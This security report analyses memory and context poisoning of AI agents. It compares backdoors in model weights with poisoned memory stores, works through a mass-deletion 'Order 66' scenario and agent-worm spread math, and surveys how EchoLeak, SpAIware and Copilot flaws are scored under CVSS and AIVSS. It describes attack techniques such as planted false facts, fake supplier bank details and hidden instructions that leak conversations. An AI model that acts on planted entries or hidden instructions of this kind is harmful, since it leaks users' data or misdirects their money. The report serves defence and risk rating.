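| Users reached | Everyone who uses the model or a copy of it | Everyone whose assistant reads the store, often one person |
| Precision of the trigger | A phrase, date or subject; near misses may also work | Usually the subject of a request, or a tuned phrase |
| Visibility to the user | None before it acts | Sometimes a readable entry or file |
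| Detection | Scanning the model's files or monitoring its activity | Reading the store and tracing where entries came from |
| Removal | Replacing the model | Deleting every copy |

Context poisoning is the more practical attack for most outsiders. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor has to wait for a developer to collect them and train a model, and may never learn whether the attack worked. A poisoned email can reach a mailbox within seconds, and the attacker can rewrite it if it fails.

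A backdoor in a model's weights is hard for filters to catch because the prompt that triggers it doesn't have to contain anything suspicious. The trigger can be as ordinary as the year 2024. Attackers can also use writing style or sentence structure as a trigger, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). A poisoned memory has to return to the context window as text, so the operator can inspect it, although plausible false facts often get past filters.

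Detection methods may overlap more than they appear to in the table. Pulipaka and colleagues found that successful memory attacks drew more of the model's attention to the malicious text, relative to the rest of the document. A company that runs its own model could look for this signal and for the unusual attention patterns of triggers for backdoors in the weights. But the attention signal differed between models, so one detector might not work for all of them.

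### What replacing the model leaves behind

| Clean-up | Backdoor in the weights | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model, keep the memory | Gone, if the new model is clean | Still there |
| Wipe the memory, keep the model | Still there | Gone, if no other store has a copy |

The new model must not be a descendant of the old one, because a fine-tuned or compressed copy may have inherited the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* showed that retraining the same model is less certain to work than replacing it, although Matsuoka cites a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively and did not require knowing the trigger. Cutting out the responsible part of the network is also difficult. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of language-switching backdoors, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, though disabling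 certain other features could suppress the response.

The top right cell matters even to people who have never suspected an attack. Providers regularly replace their models while users keep their saved memories, so several models may process the same poisoned entry. An entry that had no effect on the old model could become harmful after an update, since newer models were not reliably safer in Leong's tests.

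That the entry stays in the store follows from how the software works. Whether a new model would act on it is less certain, and researchers have tested only parts of this:

- Models do act on entries that they did not write, such as the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted directly.
- The effect varies widely with the model. In Chen and colleagues' health-records tests, GPT-3.5 carried out the harmful action after 92–98% of successful retrievals, compared with 8–22% for Llama 3.
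- The full sequence, in which one model saves the entry and its replacement later acts on it, has much weaker support. Leong had GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 write to a shared store that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini then read, but ran this before fixing the memory-tool bug and states that transfer "was not demonstrated here".

Transfer is therefore plausible, and probably common for entries that state a simple false fact in plain English. A company that changes models after an incident should check the memory before connecting it to the new one.

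### Order 66

Matsuoka combines both kinds of attack in a scenario named after Order 66 from *Star Wars*, in which soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders when they receive an order. In his version, many AI agents carry a dormant rule to delete every file they can reach, and a later message activates it. The rule may be in the weights, in memory or in a configuration file. The message can come from someone other than the person who planted the rule.

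Every version of the attack has six requirements. The rule must be present, survive until needed and meet its trigger. The agent must have permission to act and something important within reach, and the victims must fail to contain the damage or recover. The attack also needs one of three routes to a large number of agents:

| Route | How the rule reaches many agents | How the trigger reaches them |
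|---|---|---|
| Before release | A popular model or add-on contains it | A widely distributed message |
| After release | Shared memory or other stored text contains it | A widely distributed message |
| Worm | Infected agents pass it on | Infected agents pass it on |

Scanning models for backdoors blocks only part of the first route. To block all three routes without removing any of the six common requirements, defenders must either stop both mass-distributed triggers and worms, or stop all three methods by which the rule spreads. Removing one of the six requirements is simpler, for example with an external program that refuses bulk deletions. Backups that the agents can't alter also help, because they limit the damage even if nobody finds the rule. These controls work equally well whether the rule is stored in weights or in memory.

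A secret trigger gives its maker little lasting control, because anyone who learns the phrase can use it against every copy of the model. An attack could also combine a slight harmful tendency in the model's weights with a poisoned memory that completes it. Testing either part alone might find nothing.

Matsuoka found no public case of the whole attack, and he warns that success rates from experiments on its separate parts may not hold when someone combines them. His analysis is most useful for planning defences, and he does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

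### Can shared memory reach as many people as a model?

A poisoned entry in a private memory normally affects one person. If a company gives all its agents the same store, one entry can affect the whole staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 employees use such a store and 5% of them ask about invoices in a given month, once each. With a 90% chance of retrieval and a 60% chance that the agent then acts on the entry, the expected number of harmful acts is

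20,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 540

If 1,000 companies of that size use the same backdoored model, 20 million people are exposed, but how many are harmed depends partly on the trigger. If the trigger is a rare phrase that the attacker manages to get into the conversations of one person in 100,000, the backdoor takes effect at most 200 times, fewer than the single poisoned memory does. If the trigger is the start of a new year, the backdoor could take effect for nearly everyone at once.

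Shared memory can also help an attack spread between groups of agents that would each be safe alone. Matsuoka gives an invented example with networked agents, which can write to shared stores or send messages, and more isolated agents, which use some of what the networked ones produce:

| Infected agent | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
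| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group, an infected agent causes fewer than one new infection, so the attack would die out. Together, the groups keep reinfecting each other. If a and d are the rates within the groups and b and c the rates between them, and both a and d are below 1, the attack grows when

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, and 0.25 × 0.55 is about 0.14. The overall reproduction number is 1.09, so infections double about every eight rounds. In his example, restricting messages, checking imported text and cleaning agents faster together lower it to 0.38.

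A context attack can reach everyone who relies on a poisoned memory store. To reach as many people as a backdoor in a popular model, it would need a memory service that many companies share, or agents that carry the instruction from one company's store to another's. No experiment has measured either at that scale. A central store is easier to clean than a backdoored open model, because the store's operator can delete the malicious entry for everyone, while the model's developer can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

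## Where the comparison with malware fails

Brodt and colleagues call these attacks promptware because prompts can now do what malware does. The calendar invitation that streamed video of a Gemini user worked as spyware. ZombAI followed remote commands like a trojan, and Morris II copied itself like a worm. Brodt and colleagues compare such multi-stage attacks to the well-known malware Stuxnet and NotPetya.

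Brodt and colleagues' best argument is about how the attack runs. All malicious code needs something to execute it, such as an interpreter for a script or an operating system for a shell command. The ILOVEYOU worm, for example, was only text until Windows ran it. Brodt and colleagues treat the language model as what executes a malicious prompt, and they find that such prompts have a lot in common with injected scripts, which the Samy worm used.

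The comparison describes the damage well, but it is a less reliable guide to defence, for five reasons.

### Wording that can change every time

Antivirus software often looks for a signature, a fixed pattern that appears in every copy of a piece of malware. An instruction in ordinary language needs no fixed pattern, because an attacker can word it in many ways. David C therefore advises developers to be wary of filters that block known phrases. Attackers can also hide instructions in formats such as ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), as researchers did in four of the 37 attack papers that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers.

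Training a detector on known attacks may not help much. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on attempts to poison agents' memories. PIGuard caught 38% of the attacks before retraining and 48% after, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections, caught 68% before the researchers adapted it to memory poisoning and 62% after.

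Some malware also rewrites itself. Polymorphic viruses have encrypted each new copy differently since about 1990, and Brodt and colleagues use the word "polymorphic" for promptware too. But a polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can run, and a scanner can detect the familiar code at that point. A reworded instruction doesn't have to return to its original wording to work, so a scanner can't catch it the same way. Attackers can't reword freely, though, because text can lose its meaning as models paraphrase it, as AgentWorm's did. Large campaigns also tend to reuse text, so filters are still worth having against known attacks.

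Defenders need controls that work against new attacks regardless of the text's content. Brodt and colleagues rate how much upkeep each defence needs. Filters rate badly because developers must update them whenever attackers find a new method. Sandboxes need little upkeep, and limits on an agent's tools need updating only when developers add a tool.

### The same text, different results

Brodt and colleagues describe the outcome of a malicious database query, script or shell command as deterministic and that of a malicious prompt as non-deterministic. Malware can also depend on its software environment, and Melissa ran only in Word 97 and Word 2000. But it ran reliably in those versions, whereas GPT-5.5 leaked in only some of Leong's runs.

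The software around the model makes a large difference as well. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in OpenClaw and in Hermes. They measured how often each agent stored the attacker's text and how often a stored entry then influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish:

| How the attacker's text got into memory | OpenClaw | Hermes |
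|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 8% | 37% |
| An order that waits for the user to agree to something | 9% | 71% |
| A claim repeated until it looks important | 5% | 60% |
| A made-up record of a past success | 4% | 26% |
| A false fact | 0.5% | 27% |

Hermes saves things more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model called a search tool. The exact rates may differ in real deployments, because the researchers tested only one model and put much of the outside content directly into the prompt.

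An agent that resists one kind of text may still follow another. Of the five memory systems Torres and colleagues tested, ExpeL resisted false memories best, but it followed a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a public set of security tests, 92% of the time. Three of the other four systems almost never followed it.

A defender who fails to reproduce an attack has learned little. They need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works one time in 20, and they have to repeat those runs after any change to the model or the memory software.

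Attackers face the same uncertainty, but they may be able to keep trying. In November 2024, someone got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Brodt and colleagues report that this was the 482nd attempt. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining the text.

### No separate program to stop

When antivirus software finds malware, it can stop the program and delete the file. When an assistant is hijacked, the assistant itself does the harm, using access its owner gave it. Someone can delete the attacker's text from a file such as AGENTS.md, but there is no separate malicious program to stop. Torres and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into letting them in, an attack that a virus scan of the victims' phones would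 not have detected.

By contrast, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes malware in the ordinary sense, a program that uses a language model to find and exploit software flaws. Within a week, it copied itself to an average of 20 of the 33 machines on a test network.

Even the text can be hard to find. Yang and colleagues traced one case in Memora, a memory system that links facts to past episodes. A search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the attacker's text. The software then added seven episodes linked to those facts, and one of them was poisoned, so a check of the 12 facts alone would have missed it.

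Security teams have met this problem before, since human intruders often use the administration tools already on a computer to avoid installing anything. Permission limits work against both these intruders and context-poisoning attacks. David C describes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but couldn't open the user's private files.

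This rule can fail when the assistant has memory. Suppose the assistant saves a claim from the stranger's email. Three weeks later, while working on a request from the user with the user's privileges, it retrieves the claim with no sign of who made it. The rule still protects the user only if the software records where each entry came from and lowers the assistant's privileges again when it retrieves the entry. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track the origin of stored entries.

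### False facts that give no orders

Suppose an attacker emails a company, claiming that its stationery supplier has a new name and a new bank account. The email contains no request. The company's AI assistant saves the details, and when the user asks it a month later to pay the supplier's invoice, it sends the money to the attacker.

Detectors are much better at spotting commands than false statements, as Torres and colleagues also found. In Dash and colleagues' test, PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks that had a recognisable pattern, such as an order to remember something, and 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. One attack of the second kind was a document about an office network that described re-entering a password at an outside website as standard procedure.

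A defence designed for memory can have the same weakness. Torres and colleagues proposed three policies for deciding what an agent may save. The middle one calculates a danger score:

danger = type × (1 − source)

The type value is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. The source value is 1 for something the user said and 0 for something of unknown origin. The policy rejects an entry that scores 0.6 or more. A false email address from an unknown sender therefore scores 0.1 at most, and a false fact always scores zero, so this check cannot stop either. The policy can still reject such entries based on a separate score for usefulness and trust, but with Gemini it let through 70–84% of the attacks. The strictest policy, which did much better, checks whether an entry could redirect messages or enable unauthorised actions. A defender should consider what would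 happen if the agent relied on the entry, whether or not it is phrased as an order.

Tests of agents also need to check whether an agent treats a planted falsehood as true, because a test that looked only for obedience to an order could miss this. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) planted false facts in agents' memories and scored their later behaviour from 0 to 4. An agent scored 0 if it ignored or questioned the fact, and 3 or 4 only if it treated the fact as true.

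Malware can also falsify data, for example by replacing an account number that the user has copied, but it has to run on the victim's computer. The supplier email has more in common with fraud. Torres and colleagues compare their attack emails to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers. Such an email can deceive a bookkeeper without infecting a computer, and a careful company confirms new bank details by calling a number it already has.

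An assistant needs a similar check. The company can let it pay only accounts on an approved list that the assistant can't edit. This works however convincing the email is, unless it also fools the person who updates the list. Limiting the assistant's tools doesn't help much here, because paying suppliers is part of its job.

### No patch that separates instructions from data

In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because developers may expect a similar fix. He recalls that SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

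Parameterised queries made this possible, but David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications.

He advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, mainly with conventional software that restricts what the system can do. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

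Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, mainly because it understates the harm. A malicious query usually affects one database, while a malicious prompt can let an attacker use everything the application can access.

Like context poisoning, some malware has no patch. Melissa and ILOVEYOU exploited no new flaws, and Microsoft eventually dealt with macros by blocking them in files from the internet. This was possible because people can still read a document when its macros don't run. But an assistant can't read an email without processing the words that contain the attack.

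Developers can build some separation around the model. In one design, one model works from the user's request and another handles outside text. Brodt and colleagues rate this design's impact on usability as high. A less restrictive design fixes the plan before the assistant reads any outside text. An email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the details of one. If the plan is to pay the stationery supplier, the assistant could still use the false account number.

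### Does the name misdirect defenders?

Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the first version of the promptware paper, makes the opposite objection, that the word "malware" draws defenders' attention to malicious text when they should be thinking about the system that acts on it. The kill chain treats jailbreaking as privilege escalation, as though the model's refusals were the main barrier. Kodem argues that the real barrier is the software's limits on which tools the model can use, and that many serious failures need no jailbreak. A company that concentrates on making the model refuse may leave excessive permissions in place.

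I find this persuasive, although Kodem sells software that enforces such limits on agents. Some of its other points are weaker. It objects that promptware has no executable binary, but ILOVEYOU didn't have one either. It also says that spread depends on workflows and not on replication, but Morris II needed both, because the model had to copy the prompt and the user had to send the reply.

The objection applies more to the name than to the advice that comes with it. Brodt and colleagues, like Kodem, want defenders to restrict what agents may do. They also complain that developers have put most of their effort into the first two stages, injection and jailbreaking. That imbalance arose while most people still called the whole problem prompt injection, so the malware comparison is unlikely to have caused it.

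A company that thinks of these attacks as malware may well start by buying a scanner. The comparison is most useful after an attack, when investigators have to work out how the text got in, where copies remain and which other assistants received it. David C's "confusable deputy" is the better model for designing an assistant because it directs developers' attention to the assistant's authority. They can then ask why an email should be able to change which account the assistant pays.

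## Rating the severity of persistent and spreading injections

When deciding which flaws to fix first, most security teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easy an attack is and how much harm it can do. CVSS doesn't directly measure how long the harm lasts or how many other assistants an injection spreads to.

### How CVSS builds a number

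*Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies version 4.0 of the scoring system owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit. Many published scores still use version 3.1, which is easier to follow because it has a formula.

In version 3.1, FIRST divides the metrics into three groups. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. The Temporal group covers things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and the Environmental group covers one organisation's circumstances. Published scores are usually base scores, which come from eight metrics:

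| Metric | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Whether the attack works over the internet (N), a nearby network (A), locally (L) or only by touching the device (P) |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether it needs special conditions |
| Privileges required (PR) | Whether the attacker needs an account first |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component's own area of authority |
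| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | Whether the loss of each is none, low or high |

Each choice has a numerical weight. If the scope is unchanged, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

and the base score is their sum, rounded up to the next tenth and capped at 10. A changed scope uses a steeper formula. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

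CVSS version 4.0 replaces scope with a second set of impact metrics for other systems that the attack affects. It also drops the formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons to score each group. The calculator then adjusts the score slightly depending on where a combination falls within its group.

### The same leak, once and for good

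Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant send her conversation to the attacker. The attack works over the internet, needs no special conditions or account, and requires her to ask for the summary. If the conversation is sensitive, the version 3.1 vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. The sums are

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

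impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

for a total of 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

Suppose the page also plants a memory, as SpAIware did, and the assistant sends the attacker every later conversation. Confidentiality is already rated high, which is the maximum. Only the integrity rating might change, because the attacker has altered stored data.

| How the rater records the attack | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
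|---|---|---|
| One-time leak | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |
| Permanent leak, memory change not counted | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |
| Permanent leak, integrity loss low | 7.1 (High) | 7.1 (High) |
| Permanent leak, integrity loss high | 8.1 (High) | 8.6 (High) |

(The version 4.0 column treats the request for a summary as "passive" user interaction and assumes no harm to other systems.)

Making the leak permanent adds between 0 and 1.6 points, depending on how much integrity loss the rater assigns to one line in a memory store. In version 4.0, even a rater who records a low integrity loss gives the permanent leak the same score as the one-time leak, because rounding removes the difference. In the invented example at the start, a persistent entry caused 5.4 expected harmful acts, compared with 0.5 for a one-time injection.

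Duration can affect the score indirectly. A rater could treat one leaked conversation as a low loss of confidentiality, which gives 4.3 in version 3.1, and a year of leaked conversations as a high loss. But a single conversation that contains a password can already justify "high", and another 500 conversations would not raise the score further.

Disagreement over a single metric is a general problem with CVSS. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug bounty reports, describes a real report whose score changes by up to 1.4 points depending on how one metric is read, which is about the difference between the two leaks' scores.

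### Spread and clean-up sit beside the score

The CVSS 4.0 fields that seem relevant to worms and poisoned memories are supplemental metrics, which, according to FIRST, do not modify the final score. A flaw that spreads by itself and takes a month to clean up therefore gets the same score as one that does neither, if their other metrics match.

The first of these fields, Automatable, records whether an attacker can reliably automate the first four phases of the kill chain, from reconnaissance to exploitation. SecurityWeek described it as "wormable" when version 4.0 came out. The two properties overlap, but an attacker who can send the same malicious email to a million people has automated the attack, so the value is "yes" even if no victim infects another and the reproduction number is zero.

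The Recovery field fits memory poisoning even less well. Its definition, as reproduced by CERT/CC, concerns a system's ability to restore its services "in terms of performance and availability". The possible values are automatic, by the user, and irrecoverable. An assistant with a false memory about a bank account is still available and no slower, so a rater who follows the definition closely has nothing to record. Version 4.0 also has a field for the effort needed to respond to a vulnerability, but that field doesn't change the score either.

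### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Aim Labs found that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak data it had access to. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows two scores for it:

| Version 3.1 metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
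| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Microsoft and NVD agree on how the attack works and on the loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft also recorded a changed scope and a low loss of integrity. The changed scope alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6, and the integrity loss alone would raise it to 8.2. Vendors do not usually rate their own flaws more severely than the government database does. The 1.8-point gap is larger than any increase persistence could cause in the worked example.

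Both vectors also record that no user interaction is needed. The victim doesn't have to open the email, but she must ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The "zero-click" label for Morris II has the same ambiguity. If Microsoft had counted her question as interaction, its score would have been 8.2, below the Critical band.

The malicious email stays in the mailbox, where a later question could retrieve it again. Neither vector has anywhere to put this.

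### The Copilot flaw: a settings file and a local attack

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53773, affected GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that Copilot could modify project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval, so a malicious prompt in source code could lead to code running on the developer's computer. Because a settings file is a persistent store, this flaw resembles AgentWorm more closely than EchoLeak does.

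Microsoft's vector, as GCVE lists it, describes a local attack of low complexity. The attacker needs no account, but the user has to take some action. The scope is unchanged and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, which gives a score of 7.8. A June 2026 copy of the NVD record contains Microsoft's score but no separate score from NVD. Because all three impacts are already rated "high", the lasting change to the settings file can't raise the score.

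The flaw is rated as a local attack even though its title calls it remote. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while the attack itself runs on the victim's machine. That follows the usual convention for malicious files. But the attacker's text may well arrive over the internet, and a rater who recorded a network attack would get 8.8.

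Microsoft's vectors for both flaws also include temporal metrics, which are a poor fit for persistent attacks. Both record that an official fix exists and that no exploit code is known. Applying FIRST's weights lowers EchoLeak from 9.3 to 8.1 and the Copilot flaw from 7.8 to 6.8, which is Medium. (NVD tags a post by Rehberger about the Copilot flaw as an exploit. Recording proof-of-concept code would make the score 7.0, or High.) A fix normally reduces the danger, but with a poisoned store, the update stops new infections and may leave the old ones in place. A developer who installed the new Visual Studio would presumably still have to check whether somebody had already changed her settings file. Version 4.0 drops the metric for fixes, so the existence of a fix no longer lowers the score.

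CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked EchoLeak as automatable and the Copilot flaw as not. It uses SSVC, which sorts flaws by decision tree, but CERT/CC's *Correspondence between Automatable v2.0.0, Value Density v1.0.0, and CVSS v4* confirms that the Automatable field matches the one in CVSS. The marks seem reversed as a guide to spread. Rehberger's AgentHopper virus moved between developers by exploiting flaws of the Copilot type, whereas EchoLeak's record describes only a disclosure of information. CISA's marks may still be right, since the field concerns the attacker's effort.

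### Reports that never get a score

A problem gets a severity score only after someone accepts that it is a vulnerability. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory as a "model safety issue", which grouped the problem with cases of a model saying something it shouldn't and kept it out of the process for security flaws. Only his second report, which added a way to leak every conversation, led to a fix.

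OpenAI's first decision is understandable. The planted memories in the first report were false facts about the user, no data had left the account, and a developer can't fix a model's susceptibility to manipulation as she would a missing check. But the memory write made the later attack persist. Because OpenAI had classified it as model behaviour, the persistent half of SpAIware fell outside the security process and only the leak got a security fix.

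Other companies' decisions show a similar line:

| Report | Company's response |
|---|---|
| Outside text writes ChatGPT memories, May 2024 | OpenAI closed it as a safety issue |
| The same, with a leak of every conversation, June 2024 | OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app |
| Document plants false memories in Gemini, late 2024 | Google rated likelihood and impact as low |
| Email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, 2025 | Microsoft published an identifier and a score of 9.3 |
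| Prompt makes GitHub Copilot change a settings file and run code, 2025 | Microsoft published an identifier and a score of 7.8 |

The reports that led to a fix or a high rating involved stolen data or running code, while those about false memories alone led to neither. Five decisions are too few to establish a company's policy, and both of Microsoft's cases involved the more serious harms, so they can't show how it would have treated a false memory alone. Still, a team that counts only published vulnerabilities will probably undercount attacks whose main effect is a lasting false memory. When Microsoft found 50 prompts from companies trying to get into assistants' memories, it published the finding as research on a practice, without a severity score.

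A company can publish a severity score even when customers have no fix to install, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. GCVE tags EchoLeak as affecting an exclusively hosted service, which Microsoft repairs on its own servers. Most flaws in ChatGPT and Gemini are also repaired on the provider's servers.

### What OWASP's system adds

OWASP has built a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for what the agent is able to do. The rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, among them autonomy, access to tools, memory that persists across sessions, contact with other agents, and how hard it is to trace the agent's decisions. The formula is

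AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × T] × M

where T depends on whether an exploit exists (0.97 by default) and M on how strong the defences are (1 for weak ones, 0.67 for strong).

One of OWASP's examples is memory poisoning. A disgruntled employee corrupts the document store of a company's public relations agent, which then leaks internal information. CVSS gives 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and the result is

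5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9

The flaw moves from Medium to High. OWASP sensibly concludes from large increases like this one that the company should limit the agent, for instance by shortening how long it keeps memories, as well as patch the flaw. OWASP also rates the integrity loss as high in this example because the agent's memory is "permanently corrupted". That rating supports the bottom row of the worked example, but it is one rater's choice and CVSS does not require it.

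Persistence has little effect on the score. It is one of ten equally weighted factors, so changing it from 1 to 0 lowers this score by 0.4, to 8.4. The effect shrinks as the CVSS score rises, to about 0.06 for a flaw that starts at 9.4. The rubric describes the agent, and the assistant has long-term memory in both the one-time leak and the permanent leak, so a rater could also give them the same persistence value. OWASP's examples sometimes rate the attack scenario instead, but even then the two leaks would differ by 0.5 on this factor, which adds 0.14 points to a starting score of 7.1.

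AIVSS also does not distinguish a note that expires in a week from one that stays for years, or an agent with five contacts from one with a thousand. Strong defences can reduce a score by at most a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional. Even the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm in all 180 trials would reduce the score by no more than that.

A more practical worry is that nearly all AIVSS scores fall near the top of the scale. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. Some crowding is expected because OWASP picked the examples as core risks and assumed weak defences, but a security team with ten findings would get less help from AIVSS in deciding where to begin.

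### Whether raters agree

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, tested how consistently people rate threats with AIVSS. One rater scored the threats, and eight people from academia and industry then applied the same rubric after two practice examples. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors but did not calculate a score. Pairs of raters landed in the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and the participants matched the first rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings.

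That is a good result, but the 92.3% isn't corrected for chance. If raters put 96% of threats in one band and scattered the rest at random, they would also agree about 92% of the time, and OWASP's examples suggest that AIVSS pushes threats into the top bands. Two measures in the study that do correct for chance also support the figure. The study covered payment threats, so it does not show whether raters would agree on a poisoned memory, where they first have to decide whether a false preference is a loss of integrity.

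Different rating systems agree much less. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language model applications with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's older, general risk rating method. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, with six threats rated Critical compared with none under CVSS. It also includes a factor suited to delayed attacks, loss of accountability, which measures whether investigators can trace an action to a person.

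*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems used for ordinary software flaws and found agreement close to chance. One of the three was EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. Some disagreement is expected, because CVSS measures harm and EPSS measures likelihood. GCVE shows an EPSS value of 12% for the Copilot flaw in June 2026 and 7% for EchoLeak in November, the reverse of their order under CVSS.

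CVSS can rate memory attacks above other problems. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which evaluates skills for AI agents, reports an average version 4.0 score of 4.54 for memory poisoning, the highest of its seven categories of problem, compared with 3.57 for prompt injection. However, all seven averages are low, and 4.54 is near the bottom of the Medium band.

### Four things a rating could record

The following proposal is this report's own inference from the cases, and nobody has tested it. A rating for an injection could keep the CVSS score and add four entries beside it:

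- Duration: how long the malicious text survives if nobody removes it, and whether it returns in every conversation or only when the assistant retrieves it.
- Delay: the time or event between the write and the first harm. This tells a company how far back its logs and backups have to go.
- Reach: how many people share the poisoned store, and separately how many new infections each infected agent causes, with the assumed number of contacts.
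- Clean-up: which stores need cleaning, whether the user can see the entry, and whether the vendor's fix removes entries that are already there.

For three of the cases, the entries would look like this:

| | SpAIware | Calendar invitation | AgentWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until someone deletes the memory; loads in every conversation | Until someone deletes the event; returns on retrieval | Until someone restores the file; loads at every start |
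| Delay | The next conversation | Until the user asks about that week and then replies | The next restart |
| Reach | One account on all its devices; no new infections | One user's phone and home; no new infections | Other agents; 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle, assuming five contacts |
| Clean-up | One visible entry, which the app update probably left in place | One event | AGENTS.md on every infected agent, including those without symptoms |

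Nassi and colleagues' risk ratings for the calendar attacks, which also left out duration, would gain from the same entries.

Raters should not combine the four ratings into one number, because that would hide which ones were measured. AgentWorm's reproduction number is based on a guess about contacts, while the survival of its file over five restarts was measured. Raters should therefore record whether someone measured each value, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer.

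Reach and clean-up depend on the organisation, which is a good reason to leave the base score unchanged, since it is supposed to be the same for everyone. The additions could go in an extension instead, because FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) includes a framework for extensions with its own suggested vector format. A vendor could fill in duration, delay and the effect of its fix, and each customer could add how many employees share the store. Raters would have more entries to disagree about, so someone would have to repeat the test in *Beyond the Mandate* with poisoned memories before a company relied on these entries.
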